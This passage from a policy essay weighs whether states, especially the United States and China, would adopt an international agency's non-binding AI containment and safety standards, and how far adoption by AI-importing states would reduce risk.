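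As the vendor country, the United States would feel more pressure from its own companies than from a foreign lender. Companies that sell worldwide could save money if every market used one standard, but they disagree about how much regulation they want. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris, while Google and Meta did not. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. A government that wanted to avoid international standards could easily find companies to support it.

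A government might accept peer review of a federal office, but it would find it much harder to accept foreign reviewers in a company's laboratory. Market pressure could come from the EU and would fall mainly on the companies.

China differs partly because it helped found WAICO, where it has more influence, and could adopt that body's standards instead. It also faces pressure from chip export controls, but they are partly meant to limit its capabilities, so adopting a safety standard probably wouldn't persuade the United States to lift them.

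Both countries would care whether the other is also holding back, which none of the five explanations covers well. A containment rule that slows American companies would be easier to defend at home if Chinese companies followed it too, but a non-binding standard without inspections gives little assurance that they will. Ho and colleagues expect some states to stay out of high-stakes agreements because they fear that others will secretly cheat. The dialogue the two countries announced in September may therefore do more to make adoption possible than the agency's arguments.

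### Whether adoption would reach the states that matter

Many states would probably adopt an agency's standards, because most lack the expertise to write their own and adopting a non-binding text places little burden on them. The incidents of 2026 have also made inaction harder to defend. Wide adoption could influence developers even if their own governments did nothing. A company can delay a release in one country, but it usually trains a model once for all markets. If enough customers required proof that the developer had trained and tested the model safely, meeting the requirement everywhere would be cheaper than building a separate model.

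This argument depends on the importing states acting together and being willing to go without a model. A developer may leave a small market rather than comply, and voters may object to losing a service that people in the next country still have. The Basel rules spread widely, but most states that adopted them never had to give up anything their citizens used every day.

The opposing argument is that adoption would be widest among the states where it would do least to reduce risk. States that import AI have the strongest reasons to adopt, but the incidents of 2026 began in companies' tests, which only the states that develop AI can regulate. The two leading developer states signed neither the September appeal nor the Paris text. An agency could therefore report that 120 states had adopted its containment standard even if the most dangerous tests were still run the same way.

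States that import AI agents can also cause harm. They connect the agents to hospitals, banks and electricity grids, where careless use could hurt people even if the developer did everything properly. Rules on use would reduce that risk, and the states that need such rules are the most likely to adopt them.

Another reply is that states that import AI models today may later build their own. If training costs keep falling tenfold every two years, companies in many more countries will be able to build models that only a few can build now. A state that has already put a containment standard into its law would have rules ready when its first such company appears, much as Türkiye had reactor rules before it had chosen a reactor. By then, however, the most capable models would be even more advanced, and companies in a few countries would probably still control them.

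Adoption by importing states would be useful, but the main danger would remain. For the next few years, containment depends largely on the United States and China, and an agency's standard would do the most good if one of them made it a condition for running the riskiest tests. Either government would most likely do so because of another serious incident, demands from its own companies, or an understanding with the other government.
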